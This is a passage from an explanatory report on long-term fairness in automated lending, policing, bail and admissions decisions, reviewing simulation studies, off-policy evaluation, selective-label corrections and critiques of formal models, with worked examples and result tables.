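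The gradient of each total is an ordinary policy gradient, the direction of policy change that raises the total fastest. The learner maximises the bank's reward minus $\alpha$ times the squared bias, where $\alpha$ sets how much fairness counts. It estimates a separate advantage for reward, for each group's supply and for each group's demand, and combines them into one number per action. Proximal policy optimisation, which Yu and colleagues also modified, can then use this number in place of the usual advantage.

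In the two-year example, one more loan to someone in group 1 who would repay raises the group's rate by 1/200, or 0.005. One more member who would repay but gets no loan lowers it by $140/200^2$, or 0.0035. The learner can therefore also raise the lagging group's rate by reducing the number of its members who would repay.

Suppose a group has 100 people who would repay, and the bank lends to the same 60 of them two years in a row. If the other 40 remain creditworthy, the group's rate over the two years is 120/200 = 0.60. If being refused in the first year makes them no longer creditworthy in the second, the rate rises to 120/160 = 0.75, even though the group is worse off. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding a reward for demand, which the same method can handle. In their lending simulation, the number of creditworthy people in the disadvantaged group fell only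 slightly, while loans to them rose a lot.

They compared their method with a learner that only maximised reward, one whose reward included a penalty for bias, and Yu and colleagues' method. In lending, their method had a bias of 0.02, against 0.16 for the reward-only learner and more than 0.08 for the other two. In a vaccination environment, it reached a bias of 0.01 without losing any reward, while the learner with the penalty was equally fair but got much less reward. In a task with 30 inspectors and five sites, it had both the lowest bias and the highest reward. Much of the reduction in bias there came from fewer incidents at the worst-served site, which is welcome, and more at the best-served one, which makes people there worse off without helping anybody at the other site.

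Xu and colleagues made the vaccination and inspection tasks harder for this comparison. In the original versions, all the fairness methods had about the same low bias, and in the inspection task the learner that ignored fairness did too. The experiments show that the method can help in difficult settings, but they don't show how common such settings are.

### Decisions or later outcomes

A bank can equalise approval rates between groups over the whole period while the groups' finances diverge. Palit and colleagues built a lending simulator, Eutopia, to compare banks that aim for equal decisions with banks that aim for equal wealth.

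They model lending as a performative Markov decision process. In an ordinary MDP, the policy affects the next state only through the actions it leads to, and the transition probabilities are the same for every policy. In a performative MDP, each policy $\pi$ has its own transition probabilities and rewards:

$$\mathcal{M}(\pi) = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P_\pi, r_\pi)$$

People's willingness to apply depends on how the bank has treated their group. Palit and colleagues argue that adding this willingness to the state would not solve the problem, because a bank cannot observe it directly and a group that has stopped applying produces no data. In the Eutopia simulator, however, application rates depend only on past approvals and current wealth, and the bank observes each group's current rate, so an ordinary MDP with a large enough state could describe the simulator.

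Eutopia has 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with initial wealth based on US census income data. They ask for loans of around $30,000. A repaid loan earns the bank 18% of its amount and adds 17% to the borrower's wealth. A default costs the bank the whole loan. Each person has a fixed probability of default between 5% and 25%, and within each group wealthier people are less likely to default. Each approval briefly makes further applications from the same group more likely. A group that is wealthier than average also applies more often, with a base rate 20% higher if its wealth is 10% above the average.

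This feedback alone can produce a large gap. Men start with $13,200 more than women on average. When a bank approves every application, so that both groups always have a 100% approval rate, the difference grows to $3,263,000, and men's wealth grows about ten times as fast as women's.

Palit and colleagues then trained banks with a "performative" learner, which accounts for how its policy will change future applications. After 1,000 training episodes, they ran each bank for 3,000 more, with 200 rounds of decisions per episode and ten random seeds. Figures after ± are standard deviations across seeds, and profit and wealth are in thousands of dollars.

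| Bank's objective | Wealth gap | Men's growth in wealth divided by women's | Profit (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit, with a penalty on the wealth gap | 46.5 ± 82.1 | 1.05 ± 0.03 | 4.91 ± 0.58 |
| Profit, with a penalty on the gap in true positive rates | 1,087 ± 332 | 3.98 ± 0.57 | 7.44 ± 0.41 |
| Profit alone | 1,181 ± 110 | 4.67 ± 0.20 | 7.50 ± 0.19 |

The bank with the penalty on true positive rates met its criterion early. The learner adjusts the penalty's weight during training, and within 40 episodes the weight had fallen to almost zero. From then on the bank was in effect maximising profit. It approved 65% of applications from each group, but men filed 5.8 million applications and women 1.5 million. On average, men received 318 loans each and women 80.

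The bank with the penalty on the wealth gap approved 59% of men's applications and 58% of women's. Both groups kept applying at similar rates. Men received 174 loans each, and women received 161. Only 1% of each group never got a loan, compared with 24% of men and 21% of women under the penalty on true positive rates.

By a rough calculation from the growth ratios and gaps, women's average wealth rose by about 360 under the penalty on true positive rates and by about 750 under the penalty on the wealth gap. Men's rose by about 1,430 and 780. The second penalty roughly doubled women's gains but nearly halved men's, so someone who cares about total wealth could prefer the first.

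### Testing the Eutopia result

The figure of 46.5 is the difference between the groups' average wealth across all ten runs. If men are ahead in some runs and women in others, the differences partly cancel. For a related bank whose gap was 72 by this method, Palit and colleagues also report the average size of the gap within each run, regardless of which group was ahead, which was 252. If the gaps are roughly normally distributed across runs, the average size corresponding to 46.5 would be about 75, still far below 1,087.

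The profit figure depends more on how the penalty's weight is set. In the first row of the table, Palit and colleagues fixed the weight in advance, while in the second row the learner adjusted it. When the learner also adjusted the weight of the penalty on the wealth gap, the gap was 72 ± 298 and profit was only 1.30 million. Closing the gap then cost more than four fifths of the maximum profit, compared with about a third under the fixed weight. With the adjusted weight, the bank lent to everybody at some point and spread its loans much more evenly within each group.

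Targeting outcomes did not always help, either. A bank that tried to raise the wealth of the poorer group ended with a wealth gap of 3,082 in women's favour. It had no reason to stop when women caught up, because by then their greater wealth was bringing in most of the applications. The equivalent bank that targeted decisions, by trying to raise the lower of the two groups' true positive rates, ended with a gap of 208 ± 1,329 and a profit of 6.71 million. For this kind of objective, targeting decisions produced a smaller average gap, although the runs varied so much that either group could end up far ahead. Palit and colleagues' recommendation therefore depends on penalising the gap itself as well as measuring wealth.

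Their other main claim, that the learner has to anticipate people's responses, has weaker support. With the same penalty on the wealth gap, soft actor-critic, a standard method that does not model these responses, reached a gap of 8 and a profit of 5.26 million, both better than the performative learner's results. Palit and colleagues rejected it as a baseline because it learned nearly the same score cut-off under most objectives. That is a reasonable objection to the method in general, but this result shows that a simple cut-off can keep average wealth nearly equal in this simulator.

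There is also a principled case for judging decisions. A bank controls its approvals, but people's wealth depends on much else, and an applicant can reasonably ask for the same treatment as a similar applicant from the other group. Equal wealth can conflict with this. With the adjusted weight, the bank's cumulative approval rate was 35 percentage points higher for women after about 200 episodes and 12 points higher for men after about 1,500. Averaged over the runs, the rates were almost equal by the end. A woman who applied late in the first period and a man who applied late in the second would have had very different chances of approval from the same bank.

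A wealth gap is also a poor target on its own. A bank that refused every application in Eutopia would make nobody richer, but it would leave the gap at 13.2, lower than the 46.5 in the table.

### When a default costs the borrower nothing

In Eutopia a default leaves the borrower's wealth unchanged. On average, a $30,000 loan to the riskiest applicants, who default a quarter of the time, costs the bank $3,450 but makes the borrower $3,825 richer. Every loan raises the borrower's expected wealth, so over-lending cannot harm borrowers. In the terms of *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, this simulator allows relative harm but not active harm.

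A small penalty for default would not change this. The riskiest applicants repay three times out of four, so lending to them would harm them on average only if the penalty for a default were more than three times the gain from a repaid loan. In the earlier credit score experiment, the penalty was only twice the gain. To study over-lending, a researcher would need to add both riskier applicants and a penalty for default to Eutopia.

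This helps to explain a disagreement about banks that only maximise profit. D'Amour and colleagues found that equality of opportunity widened the credit gap compared with profit maximisation. Palit and colleagues found the two about equally bad, and conclude that the profit-maximising bank also does long-term harm. In D'Amour's earlier simulation, a default lowered the borrower's score, so a cautious bank protected some risky applicants by refusing them. In Eutopia, a refusal protects nobody, and any group that gets fewer loans falls behind. Both findings can be true of their own models. Which model is closer to real lending depends on how a default affects borrowers, and Eutopia assumes what that effect is.

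The same assumption makes decisions and outcomes harder to distinguish. Because only repaid loans change anyone's wealth, a group's average gain is close to a fixed multiple of its loans per member. Under the penalty on true positive rates, men received 3.98 times as many loans as women, and their wealth grew 3.98 times as fast. Counting loans per member would have revealed the same inequality without measuring wealth. The approval rates did not show that women had largely stopped applying.

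### Those who apply or everyone

Equal Long-term Benefit Rate does not settle who should count, because its result depends on what one enters as demand. The Eutopia bank with the penalty on true positive rates passes almost perfectly if demand is the number of applications, with a rate of about 0.65 for both groups over the whole 3,000 episodes. But it fails if demand is the number of people in each group, with one group receiving 318 loans and the other 80.

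A gap can also look smaller because people leave. Suppose everybody in group A has a score of 80, while half of group B have 80 and half have 40. The averages are 80 and 60. If the people with scores of 40 stop applying, both groups of applicants average 80, although nobody's score has changed. Researchers call this survivorship bias.

Dankloff and colleagues studied it with a simulated population of 1,000 applicants over five rounds. Each applicant knows ten others, eight of them from the same group. There are two ways in which a refusal can seem unfair enough to make a person leave:

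- The person would have repaid, and the bank also refused them in the previous round.
- Among the people they know, the bank refused a larger share of their own group than of the other group.

Applicants whom the bank correctly refuses as likely defaulters leave too.

With no fairness constraint, 70.5% of people were still applying in round 2 and 15% in round 5. The difference between the groups shrank from 26.6 to 14 percentage points, but if the groups are of equal size, the relative gap grew. On that assumption, 57% of the protected group and 84% of the other group were still applying in round 2, compared with 8% and 22% in round 5. A member of the protected group was therefore about two thirds as likely as a member of the other group to still be applying in round 2, and only about a third as likely in round 5.

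Dankloff and colleagues also ran the simulation with no applicants leaving. The unconstrained bank and the bank under equality of opportunity then had higher long-term unfairness, measured by how far the groups' circumstances diverged. Some of these banks' apparent fairness had come from disadvantaged applicants leaving. The table shows the round 5 results with departures.

| Bank's constraint | Still applying | Difference between groups, in points | Long-term unfairness |
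|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 14.0 | 0.244 |
| Equality of opportunity | 22.4% | 3.6 | 0.329 |
| Demographic parity | 18.0% | 2.8 | 0.610 |
| Long-term counterfactual fairness | 24.2% | 1.6 | 0.053 |

Both static criteria kept the groups' participation more equal than the unconstrained bank did, but their long-term unfairness was higher. Under demographic parity, the unprotected group left faster. Long-term counterfactual fairness requires that a person's chance of approval in a later round would be the same if they belonged to the other group. It did best on all three measures but reduced accuracy by about five percentage points. Its unfairness score is low partly because the constraint and the score come from the same earlier work and have the same purpose.

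These results are preliminary, come from synthetic data, and depend on the rules for when applicants leave. The model also gives the unprotected group a larger improvement in every round whatever the bank does, so the bank does not cause all of the divergence. Even under the best policy, three quarters of the applicants had left by round 5, and a small difference between the groups means little to people who have lost access to credit.

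Counting everybody also has a weakness, since some people don't apply because they don't want a loan. If one group is older and has paid off its mortgages, equal loans per member would be a strange goal. Of the people who don't apply, the measure should include only those who would have applied if the bank had treated them or their peers differently. A simulation can identify them because its programmer wrote the rule for when people stop applying. In a real bank's records, somebody who gave up looks the same as somebody who no longer needed credit or went to another lender, so the bank would have to find former applicants and ask why they stopped.

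## Disputed point: whether the assumed dynamics can be trusted

In the two-state lending example, a loan to a person in state L pays off for the bank only if $q$, the chance that the loan moves the person up to H, is above 1/9. This threshold is mathematically certain, but the proof does not establish what $q$ is for real borrowers. Proofs, simulations and optimisers all work out the consequences of assumed dynamics. If all three start from the same wrong $q$, their results will still agree, so agreement is no evidence that $q$ is right.

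| Chance of moving up, $q$ | Value to the bank of lending to a person in L | Discounted loans that person gets from a far-sighted bank |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −3.79 | 0 |
| 0.10 | −0.53 | 0 |
| 0.12 | +0.38 | 10 |
| 0.50 | +6.36 | 10 |

When $q$ is near 1/9, a mistake about its value harms applicants far more than the bank. If $q$ is 0.12 and the bank believes it is 0.10, the bank forgoes a profit of 0.38 per person in L, while each of those people goes without 10 discounted loans. The bank therefore has little financial reason to measure $q$ precisely in the range where precision matters most to applicants. Measuring it that precisely would also be expensive. Twenty trial loans are enough to tell 0.05 from 0.5, but telling 0.10 from 0.12 with a 5% chance of error either way takes about 2,600.

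The larger models have the same problem. Liu and colleagues chose the score changes in their credit experiment, and Zhang and colleagues chose how people respond to loans. The same fairness criterion can narrow or widen a gap depending on that response. The two main replies are to vary the assumptions to find out which ones matter and to try to estimate the dynamics from records of past decisions.

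### Varying the assumptions

*FairSense* is a tool for the first approach. A developer lists the settings that the decision-maker controls, such as the lending rule, and those that describe the outside world, such as how far a default lowers a credit score. Each setting gets a range of values. The tool simulates combinations of these values, repeating each one with new random draws until the average result is accurate to within about 5%. Each run is called a trace.

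The tool then fits a regression to the results:

$$y = \sum_i \beta_i\,p_i + \sum_{i<j}\beta_{ij}\,p_i\,p_j + \epsilon$$

Here $y$ is the increase in unfairness during a run, $p_i$ is the value of setting $i$, and $\beta_{ij}$ measures how the effect of setting $i$ depends on setting $j$. The developer can use the regression to calculate how much of the variation in unfairness each setting explains. A setting that explains almost none of it needs no further study, even if nobody knows its true value. The researchers therefore argue that the tool is useful without an accurate model of the world, because its purpose is to identify which uncertainties deserve attention.

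They tried it on three systems:

| System | Combinations of settings | Traces | Most important setting | Variation it explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 768 | 6,844 | Whether the bank maximises profit or also satisfies equality of opportunity | 77% |
| Opioid risk scores | 168 | 1,780 | Type of prediction model | 97% |
| Policing | 105 | 2,304 | Share of incidents discovered outside predicted hot spots | 69% |

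In the lending study, the points lost after a default explained only 1.4% of the variation, and the points gained by repaying explained even less.

The opioid study simulates software that scores patients' risk of addiction. Doctors may prescribe too little to a patient with a high score. The patient may then visit more doctors, which raises the score again. Over the simulation, the average gap between men's and women's scores grew from 0.25% to 2.86% of the scale. A common method based on decision trees widened the gap more than a neural network did, while assumptions about how patients respond made little difference. This helps developers, because they can choose the prediction model but not how patients behave.

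In the policing simulation, the most important setting was the share of incidents that police discover, which a real city could try to measure. Police discovered 80–100% of incidents in predicted hot spots and 20–50% elsewhere, and unfairness between districts grew less when the share discovered elsewhere was higher. A city with this system would therefore benefit from finding out how many incidents its officers miss outside the hot spots.

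Testing every combination can be slow, and took about 119 hours in the policing study. The tool can instead test a sample in which every pair of values appears at least once. For lending, testing 33 of the 768 combinations produced a similar ranking of the settings to testing them all, and took six minutes instead of 2.3 hours.

### What the lending result depends on

The lending result, which seems to suggest that the assumed dynamics hardly matter, depends on how unfairness is measured. The regression used the largest increase in the gap between the groups' approval rates since the start of the run. By this measure, a bank whose gap stays at 30 percentage points scores 0, while a bank whose gap grows from 2 points to 5 scores 3. So although the profit-maximising bank scored about 2.5 points lower than the equal-opportunity bank, its decisions were not necessarily more equal.

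The measure also covers only approvals, not what happens to borrowers. The points people lose by defaulting might well explain more of the variation in the gap between credit scores. When the researchers looked for good compromises between profit and fairness, they found a conflict between profit and the credit gap, but no evident conflict between profit and the approval measure.

The researchers also found their conclusions consistent with earlier mathematical work. In lending, they agree with Liu and colleagues that equality of opportunity can lead to long-term unfairness. This is weaker support than it seems, because the researchers took their lending dynamics from Liu and colleagues and from the ML-fairness-gym study. They acknowledge that they did not check the simulations against the real world. Doing so would mean deploying a system under every combination of settings, which they call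 extremely challenging and ethically questionable.

### Effects outside the model

The share of variation that a setting explains depends on the range the analyst gives it. If an analyst of the two-state example varies $q$ from 0.3 to 0.7, the far-sighted bank lends to everyone in every run, so $q$ seems to have no effect on who gets a loan. If the analyst varies it from 0.05 to 0.2 instead, $q$ determines whether people in L get any loans. In the policing study, the rate at which officers discovered incidents was always at least 30 percentage points higher in hot spots than elsewhere, so none of the runs shows what would happen if the two rates were equal.

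An effect that is missing from the model is a bigger problem, because there is no setting to vary. The two-state example assumes that people in L stay there unless they get a loan. Suppose instead that someone the bank refuses moves up with probability $r$, perhaps by saving or finding a better job. Waiting for the person to move up is then worth

$$\frac{9r}{0.1+0.9r}$$

to the bank, and lending is worth more than waiting only if

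$$q > \tfrac{1}{9} + 2r$$

With $r = 0.2$, the cut-off for $q$ rises from 0.11 to 0.51. At $q = 0.5$, lending is worth 6.36 and waiting is worth 6.43, so even the far-sighted bank refuses people in L. The gap between the groups' shares in H shrinks by a fifth every round even if the bank makes no loans to people in L. An analyst who tried every value of $q$ from 0 to 1 but left out $r$ would miss both effects.

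The lending study in *FairSense* may have a similar omission. Its introductory example describes refused applicants who apply to other lenders and lose points through repeated credit checks. The study has settings for the effects of repayment and default, but no separate setting for how many points an applicant loses through credit checks.

### Real crime records from Baltimore

A simulation needs fewer assumptions if it uses real events. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) took the locations and dates of crimes from records in Baltimore, where the police began using predictive software around 2018. The researchers therefore had to assume only how the police learn about crimes.

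They compared three ways of deciding where to send officers. One was PredPol, a predictive system in which each crime temporarily raises the expected risk nearby. The other two represented traditional hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many past crimes. One of these used a map of the previous month's crimes, and the other used a map based on at least a year of records.

The simulation covered 300 days from January 2019. On the first day, PredPol and the longer-history map used all the recorded crimes from the previous year, while the short-history map used only those from the previous month. After that, each method learned of new crimes only if officers detected them or, in half of the settings, residents reported them. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting a given crime there, so $k$ officers detected it with probability

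$$1 - 0.5^k$$

which is 50% for one officer and 87.5% for three. The researchers varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the type of crime (all crimes or only aggravated assaults) and whether residents reported crimes. This gave eight settings, and they ran each one 20 times.

On average over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in most of them. The trends were less favourable:

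| Number of settings, out of eight, in which the gap grew over time | PredPol | Hot spots, last month | Hot spots, longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality between neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in officers relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Racial gap in officers | 4 | 2 | 2 |

By the last day, hot-spot policing with the longer history detected the most crimes in six of the eight settings. Semsar and colleagues therefore warn that a longer simulation might change the ranking.

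A shrinking gap can also be misleading. In every setting where a racial gap shrank, officers started concentrated in one group's neighbourhoods and were shifting towards the other's. If such a gap falls from 4 points to 1 over 300 days and the shift continues at the same pace, the gap reaches zero on day 400 and then grows in the opposite direction.

The choice of records affected which Baltimore neighbourhoods got more officers. When PredPol used records of aggravated assaults, it moved officers towards Black neighbourhoods, but when it used records of all crimes, it moved them towards White neighbourhoods in most settings. An earlier simulation of drug crime in Oakland had found over-policing of minority neighbourhoods. The Baltimore result is evidence against assuming that a system will have the same bias everywhere, but it does not refute the Oakland finding, because the city and the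 crimes were different.

Even with real records, the study had to assume dynamics. The simulated police had no effect on crime, so the study lacks the feedback loop in ML-fairness-gym's inspection environment, where more inspectors mean fewer incidents later. The researchers also treated the city's records as a complete list of crimes and gave every neighbourhood the same reporting rate of 40%. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 crimes, but residents report 60 in one and 20 in the other. The simulation would give both about 40 reports, while the real police would receive three times as many reports from the first as from the second. Semsar and colleagues acknowledge these limitations but still recommend that cities run such simulations before adopting a system.

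### Estimating a new policy from past decisions

The other main reply is to learn the dynamics from data. *Causal Modeling for Fairness In Dynamical Systems* separates what an analyst must assume from what records can supply. The analyst first draws a graph of which quantities affect which others. Each quantity then gets an equation with its causes as inputs. In the lending model of Liu and colleagues, the main ones are

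$$T = f_T(X, A, U_T) \qquad Y = f_Y(X, A, U_Y)$$

where $A$ is the applicant's group, $X$ the credit score, $T$ the bank's decision and $Y$ whether the applicant would repay. $U_T$ and $U_Y$ stand for chance. A new policy replaces $f_T$ and leaves the other equations as they are.

If the analyst knows all the equations, the graph works as a simulator that is easy to extend. For example, the researchers added the credit bureau as a second decision-maker and had it raise every score below 600 to 600. The change treated both groups alike and made it easier for minority applicants to get loans. But where the bank's threshold for the minority group was below 600, the group's average outcome got worse, because the bank now lent to people who looked creditworthy on paper but were unlikely to repay.

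If the analyst does not know the equations, the bank's records may be enough to estimate how a new policy would do. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation. The simplest method is to fit a regression to past loans and use it to predict the results of the loans that the new policy would make. It works badly at low scores, where the old bank made few loans. The "doubly robust" method corrects the regression with the outcomes that the bank did observe:

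$$\hat v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[f(x_i) + \frac{C_i}{P_i}\,\big(u_i - f(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the regression's prediction for applicant $i$ and $u_i$ is the observed result. $C_i$ is 1 if the old decision matches the one the new policy would make and 0 otherwise, and $P_i$ is the probability of a match.

Suppose 1,000 people have the same low score, and the bank's old policy approved each of them with probability 0.1, which led to 100 loans. The regression, fitted mostly to people with higher scores, predicts that 70% would repay, but only 60 of the 100 borrowers did. Each borrower represents ten applicants, so the correction is −10 percentage points, and the estimated repayment rate under a policy that approves everybody at this score is 60%. The estimate is reliable if either the regression or the approval probabilities are right, which is why the method is called doubly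 robust.

In the researchers' test, this method had smaller errors than the regression alone for both groups and led to better lending thresholds. They used simulated records from a model with the same causal graph that the method assumed, so the test does not show how well the method works when that graph is wrong.

They also examined how errors in repayment probabilities build up over several rounds. These errors hardly changed the bank's estimated profit but had a much larger effect on the groups' estimated score changes. As with Rateike and colleagues' offline policy, accurate profit forecasts were poor evidence that the model was accurate enough for assessing fairness.

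### Why past records fall short

Off-policy evaluation works only if the old policy approved some applicants like those the new policy would accept. If it approved only 1% of the low-scoring applicants in the example, there would be ten loans, and one extra default would lower the estimate by ten percentage points. If it never approved anyone with that score, $P_i$ would be zero and the formula would be useless. A bank with a strict threshold has made no loans to applicants below it, and those are the applicants for whom a fairness constraint is most likely to change its decisions.

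The records must also include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. If loan officers approved a low-scoring applicant only when the applicant seemed unusually reliable in person, the repayment rate among those approved would overstate how often other low-scoring applicants would repay. More records of the same kind would not reveal the mistake.

Repeated retraining does not solve the problem either. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models whose deployment changes the data, distinguishes stable models from optimal ones. A model is stable if no other model would do better on the population that its own use produces. It is optimal if no other model would do better on the population produced by that other model's use than this one does on its own. A bank can check stability with data from its current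 policy, but to check optimality it has to know how people would respond to policies it has not tried.

The two-state example shows that a stable rule can earn much less than another rule would. The myopic bank's rule is stable because retraining on new data leads to the same refusals in L every year. The bank earns 0.4 per person per round from the worse-off group, but it would eventually earn 1 if it lent to everyone until they reached H.

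Kehrenberg and colleagues classify methods by how much the decision-maker must know about people's responses. Some methods need only samples from the current population, while others need a mathematical model of how the population changes. A decision-maker can estimate such a model from samples, but this introduces another source of error.

### Gaps that accepted applicants cannot reveal

Selective labels also make it hard to measure whether a policy is fair today. Valdrighi and colleagues show that a bank can make serious errors if it uses only the outcomes of people it accepted.

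Suppose each of two groups has 100 people who would repay a loan. The bank lends to 90 of them in one group and 10 in the other, so the true positive rates are 90% and 10%. If the rates are calculated only from people the bank accepted, both are 100%, because everyone in that data got a loan. The measured gap is then zero whatever the bank does, so a learner cannot use it to reduce the real gap.

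A bank can instead predict the missing outcomes. Suppose it wants to know the difference between two groups' qualification rates, the shares of people who would repay. It uses the real outcomes for people it accepted and a model's predictions for the rest. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that

$$\tilde\Delta = \Delta + (r_1\epsilon_1 - r_0\epsilon_0)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true gap, group 1's rate minus group 0's, and $\tilde\Delta$ is the gap the bank observes. The bank refuses a share $r_1$ of group 1 and $r_0$ of group 0, and $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_0$ are the amounts by which the model overestimates repayment among the people the bank refuses in each group.

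| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| True qualification rate | 56% | 60% |
| Share refused | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Overestimate among refused people | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Resulting error in the group's rate | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Qualification rate the bank observes | 61% | 61% |

The true gap is −0.04, but the errors differ by 0.04, so the observed gap is zero. The errors can differ even if predictions are equally accurate for both groups. If the model overestimated repayment by 0.10 in each group, the errors would be 0.05 and 0.02, because the bank refuses more people in group 1. A learner rewarded for a small observed gap might also achieve it by making the errors offset the true gap.

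The bank can guarantee a true gap of at most 0.05 by keeping both the observed gap and the difference between the errors at or below 0.025. It does not know the errors among refused people, but it can estimate upper limits for them from accepted people with similar features. It then has to add the two groups' limits instead of subtracting one from the other. If the limits in the example equalled the errors, their sum would be 0.06, which is too high. The bank could reduce it to 0.025 by cutting the overestimate in group 1 from 0.10 to 0.03, or by refusing 15% of that group instead of 50%.

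### Learning with missing outcomes

Valdrighi and colleagues turn this into a learning algorithm called SELLF. It uses a penalty like that of Yu and colleagues to keep the observed gap small. A second penalty applies when the people the bank refuses differ too much from those it has accepted, because predictions about them are then unreliable. The algorithm therefore approves some applicants whom a bank that only maximised profit would refuse, and learns from their outcomes.

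It compares refused applicants with everyone accepted under any policy used so far. If ten successive policies each gave applicants with a certain score a 10% chance of a loan, the chance that at least one would accept such an applicant is 65%. Pooling the policies makes the estimates much more stable than using only the latest one.

The researchers tested SELLF in a simulated lending environment against several methods from earlier in this report. Each bank started with 1,000 units of money, and the target was a gap in true positive rates of at most 0.05.

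| Method | Gap in true positive rates | Bank's money |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 0.38 | 1,625 |
| Yu and colleagues' method | 0.37 | 1,627 |
| Xu and colleagues' method | 0.30 | 1,630 |
| Yu and colleagues' method, with every outcome visible | 0.05 | 1,157 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 |
| SELLF, with outright refusal below a 25% chance of approval | 0.05 | 1,326 |

Without the missing outcomes, the existing fairness methods did little better than a bank that ignored fairness. SELLF met the target on both figures the paper gives for its gap, one of which is 0.05, but the bank gained about 60% less money than under profit maximisation. Some of that loss is due to fairness itself, because the method that had data on every outcome gained even less.

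In a simulation of school admissions in Brazil, no method met the target for the gap in qualification. That gap depended mostly on students' starting points and on dynamics the school could not control. SELLF reduced it to 0.12, compared with 0.15 for a school that ignored fairness.

A third simulation used data about reoffending to model bail decisions. Releasing someone who did not reoffend added 0.1 units, releasing someone who did subtracted 0.9, and jailing someone left the total unchanged. One existing method ended every run with exactly the 1,000 units it started with, as it would if it jailed everybody. In this simulation, jail did not change people's later chances of reoffending, but in some settings of Zhang and colleagues' simulation, which also used reoffending data, jail lowered them. Filling in missing outcomes cannot settle which assumption is right.

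SELLF's guarantee requires that everyone the bank might refuse had some chance of acceptance under an earlier policy. In the last row of the table, the algorithm still met the target when the bank broke this rule. The bank could follow the rule by approving some applicants at random, but Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026) warn in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* that random approvals may be too costly, unjustifiable or illegal in criminal justice, employment and essential financial services. Two people with the same features may get different decisions, which could violate anti-discrimination law.

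Lee and colleagues think banks should not assume every refused applicant would have defaulted. Banks often have less data on groups that they excluded in the past, so this assumption hurts those groups most. Lee and colleagues propose approving more applicants where the bank's predictions are most uncertain, regardless of group. In their simulations, this improved fairness without reducing the decision-maker's expected gain.

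### Measuring what a loan changes

A bank could know exactly who would repay and still not know how its loans affect people. To learn that, it has to compare borrowers' later circumstances with what they would have been without the loan. In the extended two-state example with $q = 0.5$ and $r = 0.2$, half of the borrowers in L move up each round. A bank that tracked only its borrowers might attribute all of these moves to its loans, although a fifth of the borrowers in L would have moved up without one.

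The bank therefore needs data on refused applicants too. A credit bureau may have such data, since it tracks people whether or not a particular bank lends to them. Simply comparing approved and refused applicants would still be misleading, because approved applicants tend to have better prospects from the start.

A strict threshold rules out off-policy evaluation, but it helps in estimating a loan's effect on applicants near the threshold. If a bank approves everyone with a score of 600 or more, applicants with 599 and 600 are nearly identical except for the bank's decision. Suppose that two years later those who started at 599 have an average score of 604, and those who started at 600 have an average of 610. The loan then raised scores by about 6 points on average for people at the threshold.

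This would be field evidence about the dynamics, but only for people close to 600. A fairness constraint may lower the threshold much further. In one of Valdrighi and colleagues' simulations of delayed costs, it fell from about 655 to 580 for Black applicants. The effect of a loan on someone with a score of 580 could be smaller or negative. To measure it, the bank would have to approve some of these people at random or find another lender with a lower threshold and similar applicants.

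A credit score is also an incomplete measure of how someone is doing. Bureaus automatically lower it after a default, even if the loan helped the borrower through a crisis. It may also leave out the expensive informal loans that some applicants take after being refused.

### What a formal model leaves out

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, make the broader criticism that fairness is a property of social and legal systems, such as courts, and not of the software inside them. A researcher who models only the software may prove something about it that does not hold for the court that uses it.

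Selbst and colleagues call the failure to model the whole system the "framing trap". Their main example is a tool that estimates whether defendants will fail to appear in court. Its designers may guarantee that its recommendations treat racial groups equally, but judges can ignore those recommendations. Suppose the tool recommends releasing 60% of defendants in each of two groups, and the judge overrules a tenth of these recommendations in one group and three tenths in the other. The court then releases 54% of the first group and 42% of the second.

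The "ripple effect trap" is the failure to see how a new tool changes the people who use it. Judges might come to defer to the scores, or resist them as an intrusion. A tool that measures only dangerousness might also lead a court to give less weight to other purposes of sentencing, such as rehabilitation. In an MDP, both the dynamics and the reward would then change after deployment.

Research on long-term fairness partly answers this criticism, because it models how people respond to decisions. Selbst and colleagues recommend including at least one social element along with the technical one, and accept that nobody can include everything. Most models in this report include the applicants' response but assume that the decision-maker follows the policy exactly. That assumption may be reasonable for an automated lender but is doubtful for a court.

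The criticism also applies to sensitivity analysis. Selbst and colleagues consider whether researchers could model their uncertainty, but argue that without enough information about the context, approximations are as likely to make things worse as better. They recommend strongly resisting the adoption of the technology if the important factors are impossible to measure.

That advice is easier to follow for some decisions than for others. A court can decline to buy a risk tool and keep relying on its judges, though their biases remain. A bank has to approve or refuse each applicant by some rule. If it rejects a model because the dynamics are uncertain, it keeps its present rule, whose long-term effects nobody has measured either.

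The people who build the simulators make modest claims for them. Srinivasan describes the lending model as "highly simplified and stylized", designed to isolate a single feedback loop, and according to ML-fairness-gym's page on its *Environments*, good results do not count as certification. A toy model can refute a general claim, such as that equality of opportunity always helps the worse-off group, because one counterexample is enough. But predicting what a policy will do to a particular bank's customers requires measuring how those customers respond.

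Some of that measurement can happen after deployment. *FairSense* suggests comparing new data with the model's predictions and correcting the model when they diverge. If a bank expected half of its borrowers in L to move up, and found after 100 loans that only 12 had, it would know that its $q$ was far too high. This works best when the effects appear quickly, and much less well for a 30-year mortgage. It also covers only what the bank records. If refused applicants turn to expensive lenders that the bank does not track, its predictions about its own borrowers could stay accurate while the people it refused fall further behind.
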